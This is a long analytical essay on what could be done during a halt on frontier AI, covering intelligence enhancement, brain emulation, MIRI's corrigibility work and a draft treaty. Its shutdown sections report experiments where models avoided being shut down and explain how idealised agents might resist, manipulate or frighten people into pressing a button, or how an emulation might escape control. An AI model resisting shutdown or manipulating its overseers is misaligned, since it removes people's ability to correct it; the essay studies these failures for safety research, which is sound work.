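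MIRI has long known about this idea. MIRI's *New Paper* announced a study by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, but thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make the effects very large. MIRI added that repeated selection might be the only method besides whole-brain emulation that could substantially change the odds of building safe AI first.

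tsvibt prefers a variant that skips the embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and it shuffles a person's DNA each time. If biologists could trigger it in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could repeat the shuffle, keep the best cells and perhaps raise a polygenic score by ten of its own standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. A score that explains 12 percent of the variance has a correlation of about one third with IQ, so ten steps up in the score would mean a little over three standard deviations in IQ, or 50 points.

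That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Almost everyone whose DNA was used to build the scores lies within three or four standard deviations of the average score, and nobody has observed a person at ten. Even if the effects keep adding up that far, 50 points is about half of tsvibt's target for an average couple. A more accurate score would bring the gain closer to that target.

All these methods face an unsolved problem in biology. A cell carries chemical marks that control which of its genes are active, and an embryo with the wrong marks doesn't develop properly. tsvibt considers the genetics close to solved and these marks the main bottleneck. Cloning a very gifted adult would be one way to avoid the problem. Gwern estimates an immediate gain in intelligence of three to four standard deviations, without needing a polygenic score, though cloning can't go beyond the best available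 donor and is illegal in many countries.

Germline editing would change the chosen variants directly, in an embryo or in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first known births from germline editing, two girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui was later imprisoned for this work. Changing a trait like IQ would require hundreds of edits at once. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the effects of editing multiple variants on diseases and their risk factors, but not on intelligence. Assuming that the variants most strongly linked to each trait cause it, they found that ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, and that ten edits would move a trait such as blood pressure by about one standard deviation.

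They think it might become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants in about thirty years. Scientists know very few of the variants that cause common diseases, as opposed to those that sit near the cause on the same stretch of DNA. If a fifth of the edits hit the wrong variant, a fifth of the expected improvement in a trait like blood pressure is lost. Editing tools also cut in unintended places, and most variants affect several traits at once. Still, the calculation shows that editing could achieve far more in one generation than choosing among embryos, since a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to move a trait by one standard deviation through selection.

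Supporters of enhancement are much more optimistic. In 2026, one of them said that germline methods would very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations in the first generation, and pretty likely by three to six or more. The same supporter said the main uncertainty is whether genetic effects on intelligence stop adding up at high levels. No experiment in people has settled this.

### Editing, implants and other methods for adults

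Methods that work on adults would avoid the twenty-five years it takes to raise a researcher, and adults can consent. Gene editing could in principle change genetic variants in a living person's brain cells, and a well-known 2023 proposal argued that this might raise adult intelligence significantly. In 2026 one of its co-authors wrote that the proposal had been far too optimistic and would need big breakthroughs both in the editing tools and in getting them into the brain. The co-author still wanted a huge project to pursue those breakthroughs, but thought a small one could make no progress. The co-author also considered germline methods much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

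Biology limits the possible gain even if the tools improve. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing, and editing them afterward can't change how it developed. Some cells would also never receive the edits. tsvibt's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations.

Brain–computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. They might let a person control a machine or search a database by thought, but nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help a brain reason better. tsvibt has more hope for connecting neurons to other neurons, between distant areas of one brain or between two people's brains. Connecting areas within one brain would probably take more than a million connections. When tsvibt wrote the survey in 2024, implants had fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes killed more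 neurons than they recorded. Linking two people might need far fewer connections, but it isn't clear that two linked people would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

### Whole-brain emulation

The most radical route is whole-brain emulation, or uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. Scientists would have to learn how neurons work, scan a brain finely enough to capture everything that matters, and simulate it. The copy could then run faster than a biological brain, and researchers could inspect its workings, test changes and make more copies. MIRI's 2024 strategy update gave uploading as its example of enhancement. Soares argued that regulators would find uploading easier to judge than an AI, because the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise.

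Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain. Researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and such a map doesn't show how the neurons change with use. tsvibt writes that biologists partly understand what a neuron does within a second, but know little about slower processes, which thinking depends on. A full test of an emulation would be extremely expensive, and it is hard to say what result would count as partial success.

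A partly successful attempt to simulate a brain could be dangerous. A simulation that thinks somewhat like a brain but isn't anyone in particular would be a new kind of AI, and its size wouldn't be limited by a skull. Small errors might also change what the copy cares about. The deeper parts of the brain, which have most to do with emotion and motivation, vary more in structure than the outer layers, so scientists would find them harder to model correctly. Engineers would probably adjust the details they didn't understand until the copy seemed to work, much as AI companies do now.

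Uploading would also give whoever owned the computer the power to pause, copy or torture the person running on it, and a copy that escaped this control could multiply much faster than people can. A halt that capped computing power would probably also have to exempt emulation. These difficulties make uploading a poor first choice even for people who accept the rest of the argument, and tsvibt ranks it as riskier than the biological routes.

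### Whether people come already aligned

Yudkowsky and Soares think making people smarter is safer than asking an AI for help because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people alive have roughly the same social feelings as everyone else, and an enhanced person would have the same kind of brain. An AI that imitates human speech may have no such feelings. In their view, a team of enhanced researchers would present the ordinary difficulty of getting people to work honestly towards a shared goal, though with much more at stake.

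This is a good reason to think that an enhanced person wouldn't want everybody dead, but a weaker reason to trust that person to design a superintelligence. Ordinary human motives include ambition and loyalty to one's own group, and people tend to believe whatever is convenient. Wei Dai has argued that humans have safety problems too, such as being easy to persuade of strange ideas, and need to become much wiser before they hold that much power.

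The claim is also weaker for larger enhancements. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to "modestly smarter humans" and want to raise intelligence slowly, starting with people who are visibly altruistic, but tsvibt's target of one in a trillion isn't modest. tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists ways enhancement could go wrong. Society might be bad at raising such people, noticing when they were mistaken or lying, and stopping them if they did harm. Everybody might also trust a close-knit first generation too much, and its members might all make the same mistake.

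Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry but say a well-designed institution could manage it. tsvibt answers that everybody should have access to enhancement, so that the well-meaning majority also grows more capable and can keep the others in check. These two answers are hard to combine. With open access, nobody can ensure that the enhanced are altruistic. If an institution chooses who benefits, it concentrates the power that people were worried about, and tsvibt thinks such selection would be unfair and probably unworkable. Either arrangement still seems less dangerous than an AI whose goals nobody understands, as long as the enhanced people don't build that AI themselves.

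### Whether they would speed up AI

Enhanced people might well build dangerous AI themselves. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt explains why extra intelligence could help capability research more than alignment research. Capability researchers can run an experiment, see whether it worked and combine it with other people's results. Alignment researchers often have to understand a long chain of earlier difficulties before they can contribute anything, and the most important problems may not show up until it is too late. Capability research also pays better. MIRI saw the same risk in repeated embryo selection and said it was unclear whether the technology would improve or worsen the chances of safe AI.

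A halt would remove part of this danger because governments can find and close large data centres. They would have much more trouble stopping theoretical work on better algorithms, which people can do on ordinary computers. That work depends more on difficult ideas than on money or equipment, so it is probably the work that highly intelligent people would speed up the most.

tsvibt suggests that alignment gains most from extremely intelligent people, while capability research also gains from people who are only somewhat cleverer. If that is right, the small gains in intelligence from the embryo selection available today could help AI companies more than they help alignment.

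tsvibt still thinks enhancement would lower the risk overall. One argument asks whether making everyone less intelligent would make humanity safer. If it wouldn't, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, more intelligence probably helps. But today's level might be special in one respect, since laws and customs have had time to adapt to it. tsvibt includes this reply in the list of objections.

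A stronger argument is that good outcomes take more knowledge than bad ones, just as healing a patient by surgery takes more knowledge than cutting one open. Building an AI that reliably does good takes more ideas than building one that wreaks havoc, so a world short of ideas is more likely to build the harmful kind. More ideas would also help with other problems, such as how to go a century without anyone building dangerous AI. And if gifted people were already curing cancer and ageing, the public would have less reason to gamble on AI to do it.

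tsvibt also expects more intelligent AI researchers to understand that they are building something lethal, and to stop. The record so far is discouraging. The heads of the leading companies carried on after signing the 2023 statement on extinction. They believed that others would build the technology anyway, and a higher IQ doesn't remove that reason. It might make agreements to stop easier to design, but that is a different skill from seeing the danger.

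### Whether intelligence cures bias, and whether the gains hold up

The plan assumes that people with very high IQs would be better judges of their own ideas. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts this. The commenter estimates that millions of people have an IQ above 145, but says almost none of them work on the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. Perhaps intelligence does little to help people see what matters and act on it. tsvibt called this a good question, but guessed that enhancement would still be very valuable, along with work on other traits and on the culture in which enhanced children grow up.

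tsvibt compares the danger to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without the self-control. Genetic methods can only select for what researchers can measure, and they have a test for IQ but none for wisdom. The reply is that wisdom takes thinking too, and that self-deception has limits. People easily fool themselves about distant and abstract dangers but seldom about a needle they know to be infected, and a mind that understands more may find more dangers concrete. That is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that enhanced people would be right whenever they felt sure. Psychologists could at least study it during a halt, by testing whether the most gifted people alive are better judges of their own unproven ideas.

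Evolution gives another reason for caution. If a simple change made people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have spread through natural selection already. tsvibt answers that modern people can tolerate drawbacks that our ancestors couldn't, such as a brain that burns more energy, and that breeders can select far more strongly than nature did. Modern chickens are about forty standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, but they have many health problems because breeders cared more about weight than health. Intelligence may depend on a finer balance than weight does. Visscher and colleagues found in their models that a large change in a trait could substantially harm fertility and survival if evolution had been keeping that trait near its present level.

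Side effects look less worrying for small IQ gains. Carmi Lab warned that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia and autism. The makers of the commercial score later checked it against twenty psychological traits in several thousand American children and found no increase in autistic symptoms, and fewer symptoms of attention problems and psychosis. This gives parents some evidence about the side effects of a 7-point gain, but very little about those of a 70-point gain.

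### Law and consent

Many countries forbid even polygenic embryo selection, the mildest way to make people smarter. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France ban it, although loopholes remain, while at least two companies sell it in the United States. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies say it isn't ready for clinics. One reason, according to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, is that nobody has yet established the long-term effects on children's health.

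The same governments would have to agree on both a worldwide halt and how to handle technology for making people smarter. tsvibt warns that a state might race to build powerful AI if it feared that a rival was raising a generation of geniuses and keeping the method to itself. Sharing the technology would reduce that fear, but many voters would object to the technology for other reasons. Memories of forced sterilisation in the early twentieth century still shape the debate.

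Enhanced children can't consent to being part of a plan to save the world. Parents can give them better chances in life, and tsvibt suggests selecting for health and sanity along with intelligence. But nobody could fairly make them study alignment at twenty. Some would prefer music or medicine, and others might join an AI project, so the plan would need far more enhanced children than researchers.

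### How long it would take

An enhanced human born today won't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, as a critic of the Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area* (2026) wrote. A few might start earlier, since von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20. But nobody will be using the powerful methods in 2030. One reply under *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that spending $200 million to $1 billion could make them technically ready in five to ten years. If that work began in 2027, the first children would turn 25 between about 2057 and 2062. Another commenter guessed that a gain of even 20 to 30 IQ points would take about fifty years. If Visscher and colleagues are right that editing on this scale is thirty years away, the first people born with such edits would turn 25 in about 2080.

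Yudkowsky and Soares want these researchers to have years or decades to work on alignment, which would put a solution somewhere between the 2060s and the end of the century. AI specialised in biology might shorten the early stages, but the children would still take as long to grow up.

*New cause area* argues that starting early is still worthwhile. If humanity needs a way out and enhancement could provide one in 40 years instead of 50, the world would face ten fewer dangerous years, which the post estimates would lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. The post also calls a pause the top priority. The benefit depends on that pause lasting at least 40 years, and the pause might collapse sooner. If governments halted AI in 2027 to allow time for enhancement, they would have to maintain the halt for a generation before the first enhanced researcher started work.

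## Looking for new theory while frontier AI is stopped

Theorists could start work on the first day of a halt, without waiting a generation for enhanced researchers. Some of them think alignment research needs new ideas more than experiments. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, calls confusion about concepts such as human values the bottleneck to progress in AI safety. If he is right, more time would help even if nobody trains a newer model, because clearing up a concept takes thought more than computing power.

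The blog post *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* argues that looking for new theory during a pause can't work, because a theory developed without the relevant AI to study would have to cover every conceivable kind of AI. As an example, it says that nobody working on alignment in the 1990s would have focused on language models. A commenter replied that alignment needs its equivalent of Newtonian mechanics and the rocket equation, which researchers can work on while nobody is building rockets.

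Experiments on whether AI systems let people switch them off show what a theory might add. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes the most comprehensive such experiment he knows of. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later got rid of the resistance in three leading models by explaining to them exactly how to shut down.

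These results show developers which wording works on which model, but not when an agent has a reason to stay on, or whether the same wording would work on an agent with far more to gain from staying on. A theory of shutdown would have to answer both questions.

### The shutdown problem

The best-known attempt at such a theory began at MIRI. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and studied the simplest correction, an off button. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome meets its goals. The programmers have written down its normal goals, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a second set, U_S, that rewards shutting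 down. They want to combine these so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goals.

The obvious way is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The programmers then have to decide how much a shutdown is worth to the agent. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 unit of its normal utility to cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, or to raise it to 90 percent. Its expected utility is then:

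| Value of a shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press unlikely | Pay to make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Suppose an agent expects normal operation to be worth 10. If a shutdown is worth only 2, the agent spends resources to keep people away from the button. If a shutdown is worth 20, the agent spends resources to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might deliberately do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it. If a shutdown is worth 10, the agent leaves the button alone, but only as long as normal operation is still worth 10. If the agent then wins the lottery, it expects more from staying on and has a reason to resist shutdown again.

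Stuart Armstrong, a co-author who was then at Oxford, had devised a way to keep the two sides equal, called utility indifference. In the version the paper studies, the agent receives U_S after a press, plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E means the expected value. The correction gives the agent whatever it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts whatever it expects from shutting down, so it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down on command and won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

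Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up anything to stay easy to shut down. Suppose it writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however low a site with unstoppable machines scores under U_S, because the correction fully offsets the low score.

The second failure is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown. Suppose its normal goals value a coin landing heads at 10 and tails at 0. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm and is shut down whenever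 the coin lands tails. A more powerful agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder because it comes from the balancing itself. They had already rejected the simpler idea of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still had an incentive to resist would search for a method the penalties didn't cover, and they thought nobody should build a system that runs that search, even if the search is expected to fail.

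They also weren't sure they had stated the requirements properly. It was unclear, for example, how much effort an agent should spend on keeping its machines obedient. It was also unclear whether an agent told to shut down halfway through putting up a building should stop the cranes at once and endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days while it takes everything down. They left the problem "wide-open". But the paper did turn a vague wish into requirements that a proposal can be shown to fail, and it showed that two of the most natural proposals fail them, without running any models.

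### What later work added

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose replacing the neutral agent with an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If such a system found a way to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of hurting anyone. The 2015 paper had already raised the main objection, that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this danger is not so serious.

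Another approach makes the AI unsure what people want, so that it treats a shutdown command as evidence that it is doing harm. Theorists call this setting an assistance game, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of it. Soares and colleagues also doubted this approach. An AI built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure only about what satisfies them, would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty makes an AI open to correction only if its makers correctly specified how it should learn from them.

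The philosopher Elliott Thornley explained in 2024 why so many proposals fail. He considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent others from pressing it, or press it. He proved, under six assumptions, most of them standard principles of rational choice, that the agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects from shutting down. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore have no preference between the two.

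Thornley (2025) turns this into a design in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which proposes that developers train agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins in five steps than two coins in five steps, but it has no preference between a two-step game and a five-step game, however many coins each offers. This differs from the indifference of 2015 because an agent that is exactly indifferent between two options will choose either one if someone adds a single coin to it, while Thornley's agent will still have no preference. He proves that, under some further conditions, his agent ignores how likely each length is, so it won't give anything up to delay a shutdown.

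Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this on small game-playing agents and on language models. In the games, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The researchers measured the agent's neutrality as −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured the share of coins it collected out of those available in a game of the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

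Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make an agent give up a lot of reward. Suppose the short game has one coin and the long game has a hundred. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets a hundred, while the neutral agent averages about fifty, and the loss can grow without limit. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the longer game represents. If it represents resisting shutdown, the training is meant to make the agent give up those coins. But an agent that was equally neutral about taking longer to finish a useful job would be a poor product, and a company in a race would be tempted not to use it.

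Thorstad also questions how much Thornley's theorem implies about catastrophe. He accepts the proof, but not the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of touching its shutdown button and not about the act itself. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An AI might want to stay on, yet shut down when people urgently ask it to, because the request is a sign of danger or because it cares somewhat about their wishes. An AI that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

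MIRI worries about the kind of AI that this reply leaves out, one that only appears to care about people. Thorstad agrees that the argument would work if it assumed such indifference, but he wants someone to state and defend that assumption. That seems fair, because no theorem about ideal agents can show how likely training is to produce an indifferent AI.

### The record of MIRI's theory programme

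The shutdown problem was one part of MIRI's theoretical work. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Demski mainly studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties. He also describes this as the question of when one mind can trust another that is at least as intelligent and whose actions it can't predict in detail. This is a general version of the machinery problem, because an agent that builds a successor needs reason to believe the successor will still obey.

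None of this gave AI companies a way to train a safe superintelligence. MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024, less than six months after MIRI promised to continue its research programmes. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they grew more doubtful that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

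A reader of the announcement found this hard to reconcile with a campaign for a halt. The reader argued that a pause is beneficial because people can use the time, and asked why MIRI would stop funding research that the future depends on. Even if MIRI wanted to leave the problem to enhanced children, the reader added, it would presumably want to give them as much earlier work as possible. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought the work did more good than harm. He said MIRI was still open to funding alignment research, including projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

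If MIRI had stopped this work only for lack of time, it should expect to restart it during a long halt. The reply suggests that its leaders also doubted this line of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had asked for a stop long enough to find "some realistic path forward", without specifying theory or anything else. The case for using a pause to work on theory therefore comes more from people like Demski than from MIRI, the organisation best known for the theory.

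Demski has carried on independently and wants to publish more. He thinks MIRI's secrecy slowed its research because few people could respond to it. If he is right, that is a reason not to judge the whole subject by MIRI's results. ALTER (2024), a research organisation in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel and Gergely Szucs to work on a mathematical approach to safety based on learning theory. Work on the shutdown problem has continued too, much of it by philosophers and machine learning researchers outside MIRI. For example, *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) presented a way to turn any record of an agent's behaviour into a shutdown test.

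### Belrose's historical argument

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argues that the world has already tried looking for alignment theory without frontier AI. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They did theoretical research, argued about philosophy online and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose thinks this taught them very little about aligning powerful AI and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the picture of AI as a rigid maximiser of some utility function. The 2015 shutdown model is built on that picture.

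She argues that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try something on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. Without new models to test ideas on, she expects the field to enter a "winter" in which plausible but false speculation becomes accepted wisdom. She later added that she didn't literally expect everyone to go back to pure theory, but did expect the quality of the research to fall considerably. One researcher who shared her view said he would value one year of current progress above ten years of pre-2018 work.

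She makes part of the history sound clearer than it is. She cites MIRI's admission that its efforts had failed, but the programme that Soares said in 2020 had largely failed was the more practical one begun in 2017, not agent foundations. Several readers also denied that the early work was worthless, since later experimenters took many of their concepts from it. One of them pointed out that the failure of MIRI's approach doesn't mean its replacements will succeed. Still, few people would claim that the years before 2020 were productive compared with those that followed.

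That poor record matters less than whether its causes would return in a pause. One cause was that the field was small, with only ten to twenty original thinkers by one estimate. A pause today would begin with far more researchers, and governments that agreed to a halt could pay for more.

Another cause was that researchers in 2015 had to guess whether advanced AI would resemble a utility maximiser, a simulated brain or something else. They now have large language models and agents built on them, which they understand poorly and could keep studying during a pause. One reader thought GPT-4 alone could provide material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

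Calling the years before GPT-3 a "pause" is also misleading, because companies and universities were making AI more capable the whole time. Alignment researchers were preparing for systems that changed while they worked. In a real pause those systems would stay as they are, so slow research would be less of a problem.

Belrose is still right that researchers can learn only so much from existing models. During a pause, they could test a theory of shutdown on every model available when it began, but they couldn't find out whether the theory held for a stronger one. After ten or twenty years they might well have persuaded each other of something false. Belrose would instead keep building slightly stronger systems and correct mistakes along the way. She expects progress to be gradual and put the risk of extinction from failed alignment at 1 to 2 percent. Someone who shares those expectations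 has little to gain from a pause. MIRI thinks one of those steps could kill everyone, in which case nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

### Sudden progress in physics

People who still hope for a theory often point to physics, where long confusion sometimes ended abruptly. The commenter who likened alignment to the search for the ether notes that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up their older notions of space and time, even after Einstein published the theory in 1905. The commenter also mentions Newton and Darwin, and argues that a new theory often looks like one person doing something odd until everybody else suddenly understands it. If so, a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that a field is permanently stuck.

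The comparison supports a pause because Einstein didn't need a new experiment in 1905. Physicists had been measuring the speed of light for decades, and some of their results made little sense if the ether existed. Researchers who stopped training new models would similarly have many puzzling observations to explain.

But these examples were chosen because they succeeded. Plenty of gifted people have worked for decades on problems they never solved, and some confused fields stayed confused. Physicists could also tell when they had succeeded, because relativity predicted measurements that other people then made. The commenter advised getting more people to work from different starting assumptions. That would improve the odds, but a pause alone wouldn't make it happen. If a few funders with the same background chose all the theorists, those theorists could spend another twenty years refining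 the same mistake.

### What the AI mathematics of 2026 changes

Another change since Belrose wrote is that in 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked many of the proofs. Theorists could still use these systems during a pause that only stopped the training of stronger models.

Much of agent foundations consists of questions that such a system could work on, such as whether any utility function can meet all five requirements for a shutdown button, or under what conditions an agent can trust a more intelligent successor. A handful of people have spent years on questions like these, and an AI might prove or refute a precise version of one in days. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement drafted, but never published, a letter asking MIRI to keep the team, because he wanted the theory to be ready for a period when AI could help with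 the research. Demski was also interested in using AI to speed up safety work.

A proof checker would also help with the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares consider decisive, which is telling a real solution from a convincing mistake. A mathematician or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. An invalid step fails the check no matter how intelligent or dishonest the author is, so people could accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust.

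The checker can establish that the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that these describe what people want from a real AI. For example, the 2015 paper correctly proves that the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press, and a checker would accept the proof. But the same agent builds an arm to press the button when a coin lands tails, though a reader of the theorem could easily conclude that it leaves the button alone. Building the arm raises the agent's expected normal utility given no press, so by the theorem's measure the agent gives up nothing. Soares and colleagues found this by thinking of an awkward case.

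An assumption can cause the same trouble. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that in some unfamiliar situations, nearly every goal an agent might have learned would lead it to avoid shutdown. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that on this assumption, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely than chance to steal an albino one. Real models generalise much better, so the theorem can be valid and still reveal little about them.

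Theorists don't agree on what would count as solving the shutdown problem. The 2015 paper has five requirements. Thornley has three, and doesn't separately require that an agent's creations obey. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether an AI shuts down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In *Human Control* (2023), the problem is solved if people's expected utility is at least zero. An agent could pass one of these tests and fail another, and a proof checker can't determine which test is the right one.

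AI could also help with definitions by searching for counterexamples like the coin and the arm. A counterexample may be hard to invent, but people can usually recognize the problem once they see it. Running this search thousands of times would be better than waiting for a few theorists to think of everything. A definition that survived could still have counterexamples that nobody had found, and people would have to be careful about relying on a capable AI to report every flaw it found.

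So AI mathematics makes theory a more plausible use of a pause than in 2024, because researchers would have to judge a few pages of definitions and assumptions instead of hundreds of pages of argument. But it could also produce many correct theorems about the wrong kind of agent, which would make Belrose's false orthodoxy look more rigorous than it was. Researchers would still have to test whether training produces an agent that fits the theorem, as Cullen and colleagues tried to do in their games. During a pause, they could run such tests only on models no stronger than those they already had.

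## MIRI's draft treaty and the question of when a halt would end

Governments that could find and stop dangerous AI projects would make the world safer even if nobody ever solved alignment, whereas enhanced researchers and new theories help only if somebody eventually does.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody builds an AI that kills everyone. Over 20 years, the chance is 64 percent. If governments could stop four out of five such projects in time, the yearly chance would fall to 1 percent and the 20-year chance to 18 percent, even with no progress in alignment. Over a century, it would still reach 63 percent. Governance alone can postpone the danger for a long time, but unless alignment is solved, governments would have to keep stopping projects forever.

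### The off switch

MIRI's off switch consists of the laws, technology and institutions that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and to check that nobody is running one in secret. Building it is a separate step from halting AI development. In 2024 MIRI recommended focusing on the switch while governments lacked the will for a moratorium.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares this course with three others. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, the United States could instead race to superintelligence in a national project, governments could leave the companies mostly alone, or countries could threaten to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI considers only the off switch acceptable because it thinks each of the others leaves too large a risk of catastrophe, whether from war or from losing control of AI.

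People can support the switch without agreeing that a halt is necessary. A government that worries mainly about terrorists designing biological weapons would also want to know where the largest AI projects are and be able to stop them. But the switch could take years to build. Once it worked, governments could respond to a warning like the Hugging Face break-in with a short pause, and use that time to arrange a longer one.

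### Who would join and who would decide

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted rules for a halt. They concede that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to one in stages, perhaps starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals.

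The draft depends on both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect training runs and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits at once, for up to thirty days. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of fifteen countries that decided most things by majority. The newer draft gives other countries much less say, but the United States and China are more likely to accept rules that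 nobody can change without them.

Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could keep AI chips and buy new ones under supervision, while sales to non-members would mostly stop. A country that stayed out wouldn't be free to build superintelligence, because the members could act against it.

### Limits on training and chips

The main limits are on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

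| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses the technical body considers safe |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the proposed maximum, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead and leave a wide margin. Existing models get a separate limit because many are already public. Governments can't take those models back, but they can try to stop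 people from making large changes to them.

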